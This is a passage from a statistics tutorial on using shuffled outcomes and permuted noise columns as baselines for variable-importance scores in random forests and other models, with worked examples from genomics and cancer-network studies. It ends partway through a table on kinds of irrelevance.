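The test requires only that, under the null hypothesis, the outcome is independent of the covariates as a set and the rows are interchangeable. Both p-value formulas from the section on comparing fits are then valid, however strongly the covariates are correlated.

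### A p-value for each covariate

Altmann and colleagues (2010), in *Permutation importance*, used outcome shuffles to test individual covariates. (Despite the title, their method works with any importance score.) They wanted to correct a bias in random forests, which favour categorical covariates with many categories. The method has four steps:

1. Train a forest on the real data and record every covariate's score.
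2. Shuffle the outcome, train a new forest, and record the scores again.
3. Repeat step 2 until each covariate has S null scores.
4. Compare each covariate's real score with its own null scores.

A covariate with many categories scores higher than a yes/no covariate even when the outcome is shuffled, so its score is compared with a higher baseline.

The simplest p-value is the fraction of null scores greater than the real one, with 1 added to both the numerator and the denominator, as discussed earlier. Another option is to fit a normal, log-normal or gamma curve to the null scores and calculate the p-value from its tail. *A computationally fast variable importance test for random forests for high-dimensional data* (Janitza, Celik and Boulesteix, 2015) reports that Altmann and colleagues recommended 50 to 100 shuffles for this version.

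When there are thousands of covariates, fitting a curve requires far fewer shuffles than counting. One of the datasets that Janitza and colleagues used has 6,033 genes. A Bonferroni correction at the 5% level then requires a p-value of about 0.000008, and counting needs at least about 120,000 shuffles to produce one that small. A fitted curve can produce one with 100 shuffles, but it is reliable only if the curve's shape is right far beyond the largest null score. If high scores are more common under the null than the curve implies, the p-values will be too small.

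### Shuffling whole rows of covariates instead

In the four-person table in the first section, a whole-row shuffle and an outcome shuffle gave the same data in a different row order. To see why the two always give the same test if the model has no other inputs, suppose the random order $\pi$ puts the covariates of person $\pi(i)$ next to the outcome of person $i$. The shuffled table then contains the pairs

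$$(x_{\pi(i)},\, y_i), \quad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

Shuffling whole covariate rows with a permutation $\pi$ gives the pairs $(x_{\pi(i)},\, y_i)$. Substituting $j = \pi(i)$ rewrites them as $(x_j,\, y_{\pi^{-1}(j)})$, the same pairs that shuffling the outcomes with $\pi^{-1}$ produces. Each permutation has exactly one inverse, so if all permutations are equally likely, their inverses are too. The two methods are therefore equally likely to produce any given set of pairs, and a training procedure that ignores row order has the same null distribution under both.

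This no longer holds if some input stays in place. Suppose the model also uses each person's age, $a_i$. Shuffling the rows of the other covariates gives $(x_{\pi(i)}, a_i, y_i)$, which keeps the link between age and the outcome but breaks the link between age and the other covariates. Shuffling the outcome gives $(x_i, a_i, y_{\pi(i)})$, which does the opposite. The model can still use age to predict the outcome in the first case, but no input helps it do so in the second.

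### A cheaper baseline

Outcome shuffles take a lot of computation. Janitza and colleagues ran Altmann's method with 500 shuffles and 5,000 trees per forest, or 2.5 million trees for each dataset. They also describe a test by Hapfelmeier and Ulm that shuffles one covariate at a time and trains 400 forests for each covariate. With 6,033 genes, that would take about 2.4 million forests.

Their own method takes two forests and no shuffled outcomes:

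1. Split the rows into two halves and train a forest on each half.
2. Compute each covariate's permutation importance for each forest, using the half that the forest has not seen, and average the two scores.
3. Collect all the scores that are zero or negative. These probably belong to irrelevant covariates, because shuffling a useful column should make the predictions worse.
4. Add a mirror image of each negative score, so that −0.002 also contributes +0.002. The result is the null distribution.
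5. The p-value of a covariate is the share of the null distribution above its score.

For example, if 2,400 of 5,000 covariates have negative scores and none scores exactly zero, the null distribution has 4,800 values. If 24 of those values are higher than a covariate's score, its p-value is 24/4,800, or 0.005.

The mirroring works only if the scores of irrelevant covariates are symmetric around zero. A forest's usual permutation importance, which scores each tree on the rows left out of its training, fails this condition. In tests with 100 irrelevant covariates, it gave many small negative scores and a few large positive ones. Janitza and colleagues think this happens because the trees share training rows, so a chance association in those rows repeatedly raises the same covariate's score. Two forests trained on separate halves of the data share no training rows.

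The method was tested on covariates from five gene datasets, each with 2,000 to 7,129 genes and 60 to 102 patients, paired with shuffled or simulated outcomes. It kept false positives at the intended rate and had at least as much power as Altmann's method, while needing far less computation.

Another advantage is that the null scores come from a model trained on the real outcome, so they show how noise covariates score when informative ones are present. But the method needs many irrelevant covariates, and it gives all covariates the same baseline, so unlike Altmann's method, it doesn't correct for bias in columns with many categories. Janitza and colleagues avoided this bias by testing only continuous covariates. The method also gives a p-value of exactly zero to any covariate that scores above the largest mirrored value.

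### Shuffled labels in a cancer network

Outcome shuffles can also provide a baseline for parts of a model that have no column to shuffle. P-NET is a neural network that uses genetic data from 1,013 prostate cancer patients to predict whether the cancer has spread. Its hidden nodes represent 9,229 genes and 3,073 biological pathways, arranged in six layers, and two nodes are connected only if biologists have recorded a relationship between them. The attribution method DeepLIFT gives each node an importance score, and researchers interpret the high-scoring nodes as genes and pathways involved in metastasis.

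Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, trained P-NET 51 times in each of three settings, with a different random seed each time. The first setting used the real data and the second used shuffled labels. In the third, they made every input perfectly predictive by setting all genes to mutated and amplified in patients with metastasis and to normal in everyone else. Every gene was then equally informative, so any consistent difference between the nodes' scores had to come from the network's connections.

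The measure of accuracy was AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with metastasis above a random patient without it. As expected, AUC was close to 0.5 with shuffled labels, which is no better than guessing, and close to 1 with the perfect inputs.

With shuffled labels, the importance scores were about as large as with real labels and were similar from one network to the next. Their correlation with the real scores was 0.48, compared with 0.25 for the scores from perfect inputs. Networks that had learned nothing useful about metastasis could therefore account for nearly a quarter of the variation in the real scores (0.48² ≈ 0.23).

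Much of this seems to come from a node's position in the network. With both real and shuffled labels, nodes tended to score higher if many other nodes fed into them, directly or indirectly, or if many of the network's shortest paths passed through them. P-NET's existing adjustment for each node's number of direct connections didn't remove this pattern.

To correct the scores, Esser-Skala and Fortelny averaged them over the networks in each setting, rescaled the real and shuffled-label scores to have the same distribution, and subtracted the shuffled-label scores from the real ones. The gene AR, which has a well-established role in prostate cancer, kept a strongly positive score. So did MDM4, which P-NET's developers had supported with experiments. TP53, a gene with many functions, had a high original score but a negative corrected one. Its high original score was therefore no evidence that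 it matters to metastasis, though it may still be relevant.

They then trained P-NET on four cancers from another dataset: lung, breast, colorectal and prostate. The correlations between the scores for different cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 after it. The high original correlations suggest that the scores mostly reflected something the four networks had in common, such as their connections. The drop in correlation is weaker evidence that the corrected scores are right, because adding random noise would also have reduced the correlations.

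Esser-Skala and Fortelny also don't say whether each network had its own shuffled labels. If all 51 shared one set, chance associations in that set could explain some of the similarity between their scores, but not all of it, because the networks with perfect inputs also agreed on which nodes scored highly.

Comparing accuracy would not have revealed any of this. P-NET predicts metastasis much better with real labels than with shuffled ones, so it has learned something from the data, but its importance scores can still partly reflect its connections. Accuracy also does not show how much the scores depend on the seed. The networks trained on real data were about equally accurate, but in two of the six layers the published network's top node ranked only second in the retrained networks. In DTox, a similar model for drug toxicity, the correlation between scores from two seeds ranged from −0.98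 to 0.98.

### Rows that are not interchangeable

All the shuffles so far assume that any row could have swapped outcomes with any other row. This is false for time series, for repeated measurements of the same people and for patients from different hospitals. In these cases, a free shuffle, which allows every order, destroys patterns that real irrelevant covariates have, so the baseline becomes too easy to beat.

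Suppose a table covers 400 days, and the covariate and the outcome are unrelated. Each has a correlation of 0.9 with its own value on the previous day, so both drift slowly, and two slow drifts can easily run in parallel for weeks by luck. The standard deviation of their chance correlation is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho_x\rho_y}{1-\rho_x\rho_y}},$$

where $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the two day-to-day correlations. Here it is 0.15. A free shuffle removes the drift, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.05 and puts the 5% cutoff at about 0.1 in either direction. The irrelevant covariate exceeds that cutoff 53% of the time. If only one of the two series drifts, $\rho_x\rho_y$ is zero and the free shuffle works properly.

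A block shuffle keeps most of the drift. The analyst cuts the series into blocks of consecutive days and shuffles the blocks, but leaves the order within each block alone. This table shows the difference for a made-up covariate over 12 days:

| | Days 1–4 | Days 5–8 | Days 9–12 | Average change from one day to the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 4, 5, 5, 4 | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 0.73 |
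| Free shuffle | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2, 5, 3, 3 | 5, 4, 1, 2 | 1.64 |
| Block shuffle | 4, 5, 5, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 0.82 |

The block shuffle adds one unnatural jump, from 4 to 1, where two blocks meet. With several covariates, the analyst can shuffle blocks of whole rows, which also preserves the correlations between the covariates.

Blocks should be long enough to contain most of the drift but short enough that there are many of them. Three blocks have only six possible orders, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/6. In the 400-day example, 20 blocks of 20 days would reduce the false-positive rate from 53% to roughly 10%. Blocks of 50 days would preserve more of the drift, but there would be only eight. If both series rise steadily over the whole period, no block shuffle will reproduce the trend, so the analyst should remove it first.

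When rows are grouped, the right shuffle depends on whether the covariate varies within groups. Suppose 20 patients each have 20 measurements, 80% of the outcome's variance is between patients, and the covariate is a genetic variant. A free shuffle treats the table as 400 independent rows, and an irrelevant variant exceeds the shuffle's 5% cutoff about 63% of the time. The analyst should instead shuffle whole patients, so that all 20 of a patient's rows get one other patient's variant.

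A within-group shuffle suits covariates that vary within each group, such as a patient's daily dose. Shuffling outcomes separately within each patient leaves every patient's average dose and average outcome unchanged, so differences between patients can't make the dose look important.

Shuffling outcomes within groups can also expose a covariate that only identifies the group. Suppose one hospital has sicker patients and also uses a different brand of scanner. Shuffling outcomes across all hospitals leaves both brands with similar outcomes, so the brand column scores much higher in the real fit than in the null fits. If the analyst shuffles only within hospitals, the difference between the brands remains, and the column scores about as highly in the null fits as in the real one.

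Geography can cause similar problems. In *Stratifying the Digital Divide*, Kalamadi, Srinivasavaradhan and colleagues (2026) trained random forests to predict internet speeds in US neighbourhoods from nine covariates, such as income and population density. They shuffled the speeds freely to get a baseline for importance. Adjacent neighbourhoods probably have similar incomes and share network equipment, so chance associations are likely to be stronger in the real data than in the shuffled data. But they also required a covariate's importance to exceed the baseline by at least 0.10, which gives some protection.

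### Shuffling some inputs and leaving the rest

Two designs from 2026 shuffle only the part of the table under test. In *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?* (Shoeibi and Yousefi, 2026), each row is an experiment that suppresses one gene, and the outcome is how strongly that gene's activity changed. The main inputs are 768 numbers from Geneformer, a model pretrained on single-cell data. Shoeibi and Yousefi wanted to know whether adding four numbers that summarise the overall size of the cells' response helps.

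Adding four columns could have improved the predictions by itself, so they used two controls. In one, they shuffled the rows of the four-number summary and left the 768 numbers in place. In the other, they replaced the summary with four columns of random numbers. They trained the models on one set of experiments and tested them on two others, in different types of cell. The table gives the rank correlations between predictions and outcomes.

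| Inputs | RPE1 cells | K562 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 768 numbers | −0.139 | −0.267 |
| 768 numbers and summary | −0.107 | −0.124 |
| 768 numbers and shuffled summary | −0.138 | −0.266 |
| 768 numbers and random columns | −0.139 | −0.269 |
| 768 numbers, rows shuffled | 0.044 | −0.004 |

Adding four useless columns changed the correlations by at most 0.002. The real summary raised them by 0.032 and 0.143, so the improvement depends on matching each summary to the right experiment. An outcome shuffle could not have tested this, because it would also have removed the signal from the 768 numbers.

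The predictions were still poor. The model did worse with the real 768 numbers than with the same numbers with their rows shuffled, so whatever it had learned from the real ones was misleading in the new cells.

Shoeibi and Yousefi fixed the controls and their random seeds before seeing the results, so they could not redraw a control until they got a convenient result. But they drew each control only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between shuffles.

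The shuffle was also unrestricted, although the rows had a clear structure. In the training data, the outcome had a rank correlation of 0.705 with the number of cells measured, which depended mostly on which gene the experiment targeted. A summary that only reflected the number of cells could therefore have beaten its shuffled copy in that data. In the validation data, the number of cells alone explained 43% of the outcome's variance, and adding the summary explained only another 0.2%. Shuffling the summary among experiments with similar numbers of cells would have tested this directly. The number of cells is a less likely explanation for the improvement in the new cells, where Shoeibi and Yousefi had calculated the outcome from a fixed number of cells.

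Behrens, Nolde and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing case-mix from context heterogeneity in prognostic regression model synthesis settings*, shuffled only the site labels. They used 300 records from a two-centre trial in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, with 38 measurements as covariates and a later score for the effect of the disease as the outcome. They wanted to know whether similar patients at the two centres needed different prediction models. Their method fits a separate model for each site and splits the variance of the predictions into parts due to the patients' characteristics, differences between the sites' models (the context share), and the overlap between the two.

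The context share was 41% with the real labels and 14.1% with shuffled labels, even though shuffling leaves no real site differences to find. The share stays above zero because two flexible models fitted to different records will differ by chance, and because the training procedure rewards differences between sites. Comparing 41% with zero would therefore have exaggerated the evidence.

Other measures from the same control gave different impressions:

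| Measure | Real site labels | Shuffled site labels |
|---|---|---|
| Context share of variance across all records | 41% | 14.1% |
| Context share from the difference between site averages | 18.6% | 1.37% |
| Typical change in a prediction after switching to the other site's model | about 0.7 | 0.51 |

The difference between site averages is nearly 14 times as large with real labels as with shuffled ones, which is good evidence of a real difference between the centres. The typical change in a prediction is only about 40% larger with real labels, so most of it could be noise. Someone who saw only one of these rows could be much too confident or much too sceptical.

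### When all the signal disappears

The main objection to shuffling the outcome is that it removes the signal from every covariate at once. Unlike a combined fit, it therefore can't show what importance scores noise covariates get when fitted alongside real ones.

This can make the test either too lenient or too strict. In the earlier ridge regression example, the irrelevant $X_2$ had a coefficient of about 0.13 because the penalty shifted part of $X_1$'s effect onto it. Shuffling the outcome removes that effect, so the $X_2$ coefficient averages zero across shuffles. With 100 rows, the 5% cutoff is also about 0.13, and the unshuffled $X_2$ coefficient exceeds it about half the time. With 400 rows, the cutoff falls to 0.07, and the coefficient exceeds it about 99% of the time.

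Ordinary least squares has the opposite problem, because the shuffle turns the real covariates' signal into noise, as in the permuted fit of the three-covariate example. If the real covariates explain half the outcome's variance, the null coefficients vary about 1.4 times as much as they should. An irrelevant covariate's coefficient then exceeds the 5% cutoff only about 0.6% of the time, and the test will also miss some weak real effects.

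A high score against Kalamadi and colleagues' shuffled baseline shows only that a covariate did better than it would if none of the covariates predicted internet speed. If income affects speed and education is merely correlated with income, education can still beat the baseline. Kalamadi and colleagues overlook this limitation. They point out that a covariate can appear important because it is correlated with another, but they suggest that their baseline solves the problem by breaking every covariate's link to the outcome at once.

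Hapfelmeier and Ulm's test avoids this by shuffling one covariate at a time and retraining, so the other covariates keep their signal. The shuffled covariate still loses its correlations with them, as in a column-wise shuffle. Knockoffs can preserve both the signal and the correlations, if the analyst can build them.

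## How added noise columns change the model and its scores

The combined fit trains the model on real and permuted columns together so that both are subject to the same conditions. Its results apply to the original model only if the model uses the real columns in roughly the same way after the permuted copies are added. This was true in the three-covariate regression, where $X_1$ scored 101 with or without permuted columns, but it is often not true in tree ensembles.

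### Noise columns that improve predictions

In *Getting Better from Worse*, Mentch and Zhou (2022) added noise columns to the training data for bagging and called the method augmented bagging. Bagging trains each tree on a random resample of the rows and averages the trees' predictions. Unlike a random forest, it lets every split consider every column.

Their simulated tables had 100 rows and five correlated covariates that all affected the outcome. They added between 1 and 250 columns of random numbers, measured the error on 1,000 new rows, and repeated each setting 500 times. They also varied the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the outcome variance that the covariates explain divided by the variance they don't. For comparison, they trained ordinary random forests on the five real covariates.

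| Signal-to-noise ratio | Variance explained | Error as independent noise columns are added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | Keeps falling, and beats the best random forest from about 25 columns |
| 0.05 | 5% | Keeps falling, and beats the best random forest from about 50 columns |
| 0.09 | 8% | Levels off at about 50 columns without reaching the best random forest |
| 0.14 | 12% | Falls until about 50 columns, then rises |
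| 0.42 to 2.07 | 30% to 67% | Rises |

At the four lowest ratios, ordinary bagging was worse than any random forest that considered fewer columns per split. Adding noise columns alone therefore turned the worst model into the best one when the data were noisy enough. Noise columns that were correlated with a real covariate but added no information to it helped at somewhat higher ratios too.

Mentch and Zhou then used 14 real datasets with between 4 and 1,142 covariates. They tuned the number of added columns, from half to twice the number of real ones, and their correlation with the real ones. As they added more random noise to the outcome, augmented bagging came to beat ordinary bagging in 12 of the 14 datasets. The two exceptions had the most covariates, many of which may already have been noise. The comparison slightly favored augmented bagging, because only it had extra settings to tune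 and it was compared with ordinary bagging rather than a tuned random forest.

### Noise as shrinkage

With 100 rows, a noise column typically has a correlation of about 0.1 with the outcome by chance, and the strongest of 25 such columns has a correlation of about 0.22. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01, the true correlations of the five real covariates are only 0.05 to 0.07, so many of the splits use noise columns. These splits group the rows in ways unrelated to the signal. Different trees use different noise columns, so averaging the trees spreads each prediction over more of the training rows and pulls it towards the overall average.

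This pull is called shrinkage. It helps when the covariates explain 1% of the variance, because the overall average is then hard to improve on, but it discards real signal when they explain two thirds.

The effect is easiest to see in an average of many linear models that each select some of the columns. If the columns are uncorrelated, a column's coefficient in each model is either its ordinary least-squares value or zero. The averaged coefficient is then

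$$\gamma_j\,\hat\beta_j,$$

where $\hat\beta_j$ is the least-squares coefficient and $\gamma_j$ is the share of models that include column j. Adding noise columns lowers $\gamma_j$, especially for weak covariates, because chance correlations beat those most easily.

Noise columns can even reproduce ridge regression. Suppose a linear model has more columns than rows, and that of all the coefficients that fit the training data perfectly, it uses those with the smallest sum of squares. If $\mathbf{X}$ holds the real columns and $\mathbf{N}$ the noise columns, the real columns' coefficients are

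$$\mathbf{X}^\top(\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}^\top + \mathbf{N}\mathbf{N}^\top)^{-1}y.$$

If each of q noise columns has a variance of $\lambda/q$, each diagonal entry of $\mathbf{N}\mathbf{N}^\top$ is a sum of q squares that approaches $\lambda$ as q grows, and the off-diagonal entries approach zero. The formula then becomes that of ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$, a result that Mentch and Zhou credit to Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez. Permuted copies of standardised columns have a variance of 1, so q copies act roughly like a penalty of q when they far outnumber the rows. *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (2023) argues heuristically that the noise columns bias the coefficients slightly less than the matching ridge penalty does.

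Adding even a column with the same value in every row can change a random forest. No tree can split on such a column, but it still takes up a place in the random selection of columns that a split may consider. *Closed-Form Beta Distribution Estimation from Sparse Statistics with Random Forest Implicit Regularization* (2025) adds constant columns to get this effect and reports better predictions.

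More recent simulations suggest that the benefit is limited to noisy data. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *When do Random Forests work?*, kept the signal-to-noise ratio moderate and added irrelevant covariates. In both bagging and random forests, the predictions varied less between training sets but had more systematic error, which came to dominate. Bagging tended to do better than random forests in this setting, unless the covariates were correlated with each other.

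### Better accuracy without information

Pure noise can improve predictions. When a combined fit is more accurate, the more likely explanation is that the model was fitting too much noise before the copies were added. Better accuracy does not show that the added columns carry information or that the shuffle failed.

The same problem affects any test that removes some columns, retrains the model and checks whether the error rises, as LOCO does. Removing noise columns also removes their shrinkage, so the error can rise even if they contain no information. Mentch and Zhou propose replacing the columns instead, so that both models have the same number of columns. They use a permutation test that Mentch had developed with Tim Coleman and Wei Peng:

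1. Train one ensemble of trees on the full table, and another on a table where random substitutes replace the columns under test.
2. Measure both errors on the same new rows. Call the second error minus the first $d_0$.
3. Pool the trees, deal them randomly into two new ensembles, and compute the difference in error again. Repeat this P times to get $d_1, \dots, d_P$.
4. Calculate the p-value,

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : d_i \ge d_0\}}{P + 1}.$$

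If the real columns are no better than their substitutes, it makes little difference which ensemble a tree belongs to, and $d_0$ should look like the other differences. (The printed algorithm has the inequality reversed, which would give useful columns large p-values, but the accompanying text describes the test correctly.)

Mentch and Zhou tried the test on up to 250 noise columns, with 500 training rows and 1,000 reshuffles of the trees. A valid test should flag the noise as important 5% of the time.

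| Noise columns under test | What the second ensemble gets | How often the test calls them important |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the real covariates | Nothing | Often well above 5% when the signal is weak |
| Correlated with a real covariate | Nothing | Above 50% in some weak-signal settings |
| Either kind | New noise of the same kind | Slightly above 5% |
| Correlated with a real covariate at 0.7 | Independent noise | Very often, except when the signal is weakest |

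The problem affects more than one test. The 2020 version of *Getting Better from Worse* used a different test, by Williamson and colleagues, and found false positives nearly 30% of the time when it dropped independent noise columns.

The last row of the table matters most for permuted covariates because permuted copies are independent noise. A noise column correlated with a real covariate can partly substitute for it at a split, but a permuted copy can't. Replacing the correlated noise column with its permuted copy therefore worsens the predictions, and the test flags the column even though it adds no information. Matching the number of columns corrects for shrinkage but not for lost correlations. Mentch and Zhou suggest that knockoffs might solve this.

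They also warn against treating their error rates as typical. A random forest with a well-chosen tree depth and number of columns per split would already have enough shrinkage, so noise columns would help it less or make it worse.

### Where the noise columns get their scores

Adding copies can change the importance scores even if it leaves accuracy almost unchanged. A random forest with p columns usually draws √p candidate columns at each split for classification and p/3 for regression. The next table gives the chance that a split has no informative candidates, for a dataset with 20 covariates, five of them informative.

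| Columns on offer at each split | 20 real columns | 20 real and 20 permuted columns |
|---|---|---|
| √p, rounded down (4, then 6) | 28% | 42% |
| Always 4 | 28% | 57% |
| p/3, rounded down (6, then 13) | 13% | 12% |

With the default number of candidate columns for classification, adding the permuted copies makes it 50% more common for a split to have only uninformative candidates, which forces the tree to use one of them. The probability of such a split hardly changes if the number of candidates grows in proportion to the total number of columns, but noise columns can still be chosen for splits through chance correlations.

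Each split on a noise column adds its gain to that column's importance. The gain, here the weighted fall in the outcome's variance, can't be negative on the training rows, because two group averages always fit at least as well as one overall average.

Sandri and Zuccolotto (2009), in *Analysis and correction of bias in Total Decrease in Node Impurity measures*, work through an example with 16 rows and three yes/no covariates. $X_1$ affects the outcome, $X_2$ affects it only when $X_1$ is 1, and $X_3$ is irrelevant. The tree splits on $X_3$ four times near the bottom, and the gains of 0.031, 0.012, 0.006 and 0.028 add up to a score of 0.077. $X_2$ scores 0.233, but 0.053 of that comes from the branch where $X_1$ is 0 and $X_2$ has no effect, so the scores of real covariates can include noise too.

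Many forests grow each tree until every end group contains only one outcome value. The gains in such a tree add up to the full variance of the outcome in its training rows. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* that this is true even if every column is noise. Raw gains from these trees therefore have a fixed total, like the rescaled scores discussed earlier, so in a combined fit any gain that goes to the copies leaves less for the real columns.

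Trees with larger end groups reduce the problem. Li and colleagues proved that the expected total gain of all the noise columns is at most

$$C\,\frac{d\,\log(np)}{m},$$

where m is the smallest allowed end group, d is the maximum depth, n is the number of rows and C is a constant. The proof assumes that the noise columns are independent of each other and of the relevant ones. With 1,000 rows, going from 20 columns to 40 raises this limit by only 7%, while doubling the minimum group size halves it. An analyst who wants less noise in the scores should therefore look at the size of the end groups before worrying about the number of copies.

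Another remedy is to compute the gain on out-of-bag rows, which are the rows left out of a tree's training sample. Li and colleagues showed that a column's gain equals the average of $f_j(x_i)\,y_i$ over the training rows, where $f_j(x_i)$ is the total change in the prediction for row i at the splits on column j. The training outcomes determine both factors, so even a noise column gets a positive average. Li and colleagues instead use the outcomes of the out-of-bag rows, so that a noise column's score averages zero.

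The group averages must still come from the training rows. If the analyst recalculates them on the out-of-bag rows, two averages will again fit at least as well as one, so the gain can't be negative. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) shows that the resulting bias is worst in small groups, where most splits on uninformative columns also occur. A companion paper, *Unbiased variable importance for random forests* (2020), adds that forests resist overfitting in their predictions but not in their default importance scores.

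### The advantage of many distinct values

When no available column is informative, a tree splits on whichever one happens to fit best, and a column with more possible splits has more chances to fit well by luck. A yes/no column has one possible split. An ordered column with k values has k − 1, so a continuous column with 100 different values has 99. An unordered column with k categories has $2^{k-1} - 1$, so one with five categories has 15.

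Sandri and Zuccolotto assume that a column's chance of being chosen for an uninformative split is proportional to its number of possible splits. This probably exaggerates the advantage of continuous columns, because neighbouring cut points produce almost the same groups and so aren't separate chances to be chosen.

In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) simulated 120 rows with one continuous covariate and four categorical ones that had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. None was related to the outcome, but over 1,000 runs, split gain strongly favoured the continuous covariate and those with many categories. Permutation importance averaged about zero for all five, but it varied more for covariates with many categories, so they were more likely to get a high score by chance in a single run.

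A permuted copy corrects for this, as in the Titanic example, because it has as many possible splits as the original column. A Gaussian probe (a column of random numbers from a normal distribution) has many more possible splits than a yes/no covariate, so it is too strict a baseline for one. For a continuous covariate without repeated values, the probe and the permuted copy are equivalent in a tree model, because splits depend only on the order of the values.

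The documentation for Feature-engine's *ProbeFeatureSelection*, a Python tool that drops covariates scoring below random probes, shows how much the choice matters. It uses a breast cancer dataset with 30 continuous measurements. With one Gaussian probe, which scored 0.0038, the tool dropped six measurements. With three probes, it used their average as the cutoff:

| Probe | Score |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.0038 |
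| Uniform (every value in a range equally likely) | 0.0024 |
| Yes/no | 0.0004 |
| Average | 0.0022 |

The yes/no probe lowered the cutoff so far that the tool kept all 30 measurements. The difference between the Gaussian and uniform probes must be due to chance, since both have as many distinct values as rows and a tree uses only the order of the values. So one random column can score more than 50% higher than an equivalent one, which is a good reason not to rely on a single shuffle.

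### Subtracting the copy's score

Sandri and Zuccolotto introduced a correction for this bias in *A bias correction algorithm for the Gini variable importance measure* (2008) and later extended it to other kinds of split gain. They shuffle whole rows of the covariates, add the shuffled columns to the real ones, train a forest, and subtract each copy's score from its original's. After S shuffles, the corrected score is

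$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(S_{j,s} - S^*_{j,s}\right),$$

where $S_{j,s}$ is the real column's score with shuffle s and $S^*_{j,s}$ is its copy's. The copy has about the same chance as the original of winning an uninformative split, so its score estimates how much of the original's score is noise.

In one of their simulations, with 400 rows and only two informative covariates, several irrelevant covariates with many distinct values scored higher than one of the informative ones. The correction ranked the informative covariates highest with only 25 shuffles. It left some bias when an irrelevant covariate was correlated with an informative one, as expected from the argument for knockoffs.

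In a random forest, adding the copies without raising the number of columns considered at each split makes informative columns less likely to be among them. With four columns per split, the chance that none is informative rises from 28% to 57%, as the earlier table shows. Sandri and Zuccolotto also say that the number need not change, because the copies compete only in uninformative splits, which is true if every split can consider every column. A forest that keeps the number at four may still predict well, but the real columns will be chosen for fewer splits.

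Adding copies is slow for large tables, and Sandri and Zuccolotto used 300 shuffles on real data. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, found a way to do it in one forest without storing any copies. Their method, called actual impurity reduction (AIR), works as follows:

1. Draw one random reordering of the rows.
2. At each split, select column numbers from 1 to 2p. Numbers up to p refer to the real columns, and higher numbers refer to the same columns with their rows reordered.
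3. If the best split uses a real column, add the gain to that column's score. If it uses the reordered version, subtract the gain.

In simulations with 100 rows and irrelevant covariates with 2 to 30 categories, AIR scores were symmetric around zero. The scores varied slightly more for covariates with many categories, which *Exploitation of surrogate variables in random forests for unbiased analysis* also found. AIR therefore removes the average advantage of having more categories, but a covariate with 30 categories is still more likely than a yes/no covariate to get an unusually high score by chance.

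AIR saves a lot of computing time. On a dataset of 364 people and 380,157 genetic variants, a forest took about 7 minutes with ordinary split gain and 9 minutes with AIR. Permutation importance took 6 hours, and the two-forest method of Janitza and colleagues took over 13 hours.

AIR's negative control uses a single reordering, so all the trees share the same chance correlations, and growing more trees won't average them out. Nembrini and colleagues removed the correlations between covariates before testing AIR's error rates on real gene data, so those tests don't show how it handles correlated covariates. They recommend growing a separate forest for predictions, because some splits in an AIR forest use reordered columns, which could make its predictions less accurate.

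### Running the combined fit

The analyst should tune the model on the real columns first, then train it with and without the permuted copies and compare the two fits on the same held-out rows. If the copies improve the predictions, the original model needs more shrinkage, for example through larger leaves or fewer candidate columns at each split. If the copies make the predictions clearly worse, they are crowding out real signal, and more candidate columns at each split may help. The analyst should use the real-only fit for predictions and for describing how much the model relies on each covariate, and use the combined fit only to compare the real columns with noise.

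Importance scores from held-out or out-of-bag rows are better for both fits, because the noise columns' scores then average about zero and adding more noise columns doesn't automatically lower the real covariates' scores. The noise columns can still change the model, so the real covariates' scores may differ between the fits.

One shuffled copy per real column is a sensible number because it gives every covariate a baseline with the same values, while extra copies add more shrinkage and take more splits. A test of whether new measurements improve predictions should use a comparison model with the same number of shuffled columns in their place, as Shoeibi and Yousefi's test does. If the new columns are correlated with the existing ones, the substitutes should preserve those correlations as far as possible.

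The analyst should repeat the combined fit with new shuffles and several training seeds. With 25 shuffles and four seeds, this takes 100 combined fits and four real-only fits. For each shuffle, the analyst can average the difference in score between a column and its copy over the four seeds, then check how much the 25 averages vary. If the sign of the difference often changes between shuffles, a single combined fit could have scored that covariate above or below its copy.

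## What a passed control shows about the information a model uses

If the permuted columns score low and the real ones score high, an analyst may conclude that the model uses only relevant information. That conclusion combines three claims:

1. The model gives little weight to pure noise.
2. Every covariate that it does weight is related to the outcome.
3. Every such covariate is relevant in the sense that the investigator cares about.

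A passed control is direct evidence that the model gives little weight to noise, but the analyst should also check the permuted columns' total score. In the three-covariate calculation, a permuted column scored 1 and $X_1$ scored 101. A hundred permuted columns could each score about 1 and together explain about as much of the training outcome as $X_1$ does.

The control is weaker evidence that every weighted covariate is related to the outcome. Low scores for the permuted columns are little evidence about any particular real column, and $X_2$ and $X_3$ in that calculation were irrelevant. To make the claim for one covariate, the analyst has to compare it with enough shuffled copies of itself to get a small p-value. Even then, an irrelevant covariate can score higher than its copies because it is correlated with other covariates.

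The control can't show that a covariate is relevant in the sense the investigator means, because shuffling it breaks every kind of link to the outcome at once.

### Five kinds of irrelevance

Raskutti and colleagues define three kinds of irrelevance besides the marginal and conditional ones:

- A covariate is functionally irrelevant if changing it never changes the model's prediction. This depends only on the fitted function $\hat f$.
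- It is predictively irrelevant if the best model without it has the same expected loss as the best model with it. The answer depends on which models and which loss the analyst allows.
- It is causally irrelevant if intervening to change it leaves the outcome's distribution the same: $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_j = a)) = P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_j = b))$ for all values $a$ and $b$.

A permuted copy has no marginal, conditional, predictive or causal relevance to the outcome. The fitted model may still depend on it, which is what the control tests. A real covariate that beats its copy could be relevant in some of these senses and irrelevant in others, as these cases from Raskutti and colleagues show:

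| Situation | Covariate in question | Irrelevant | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
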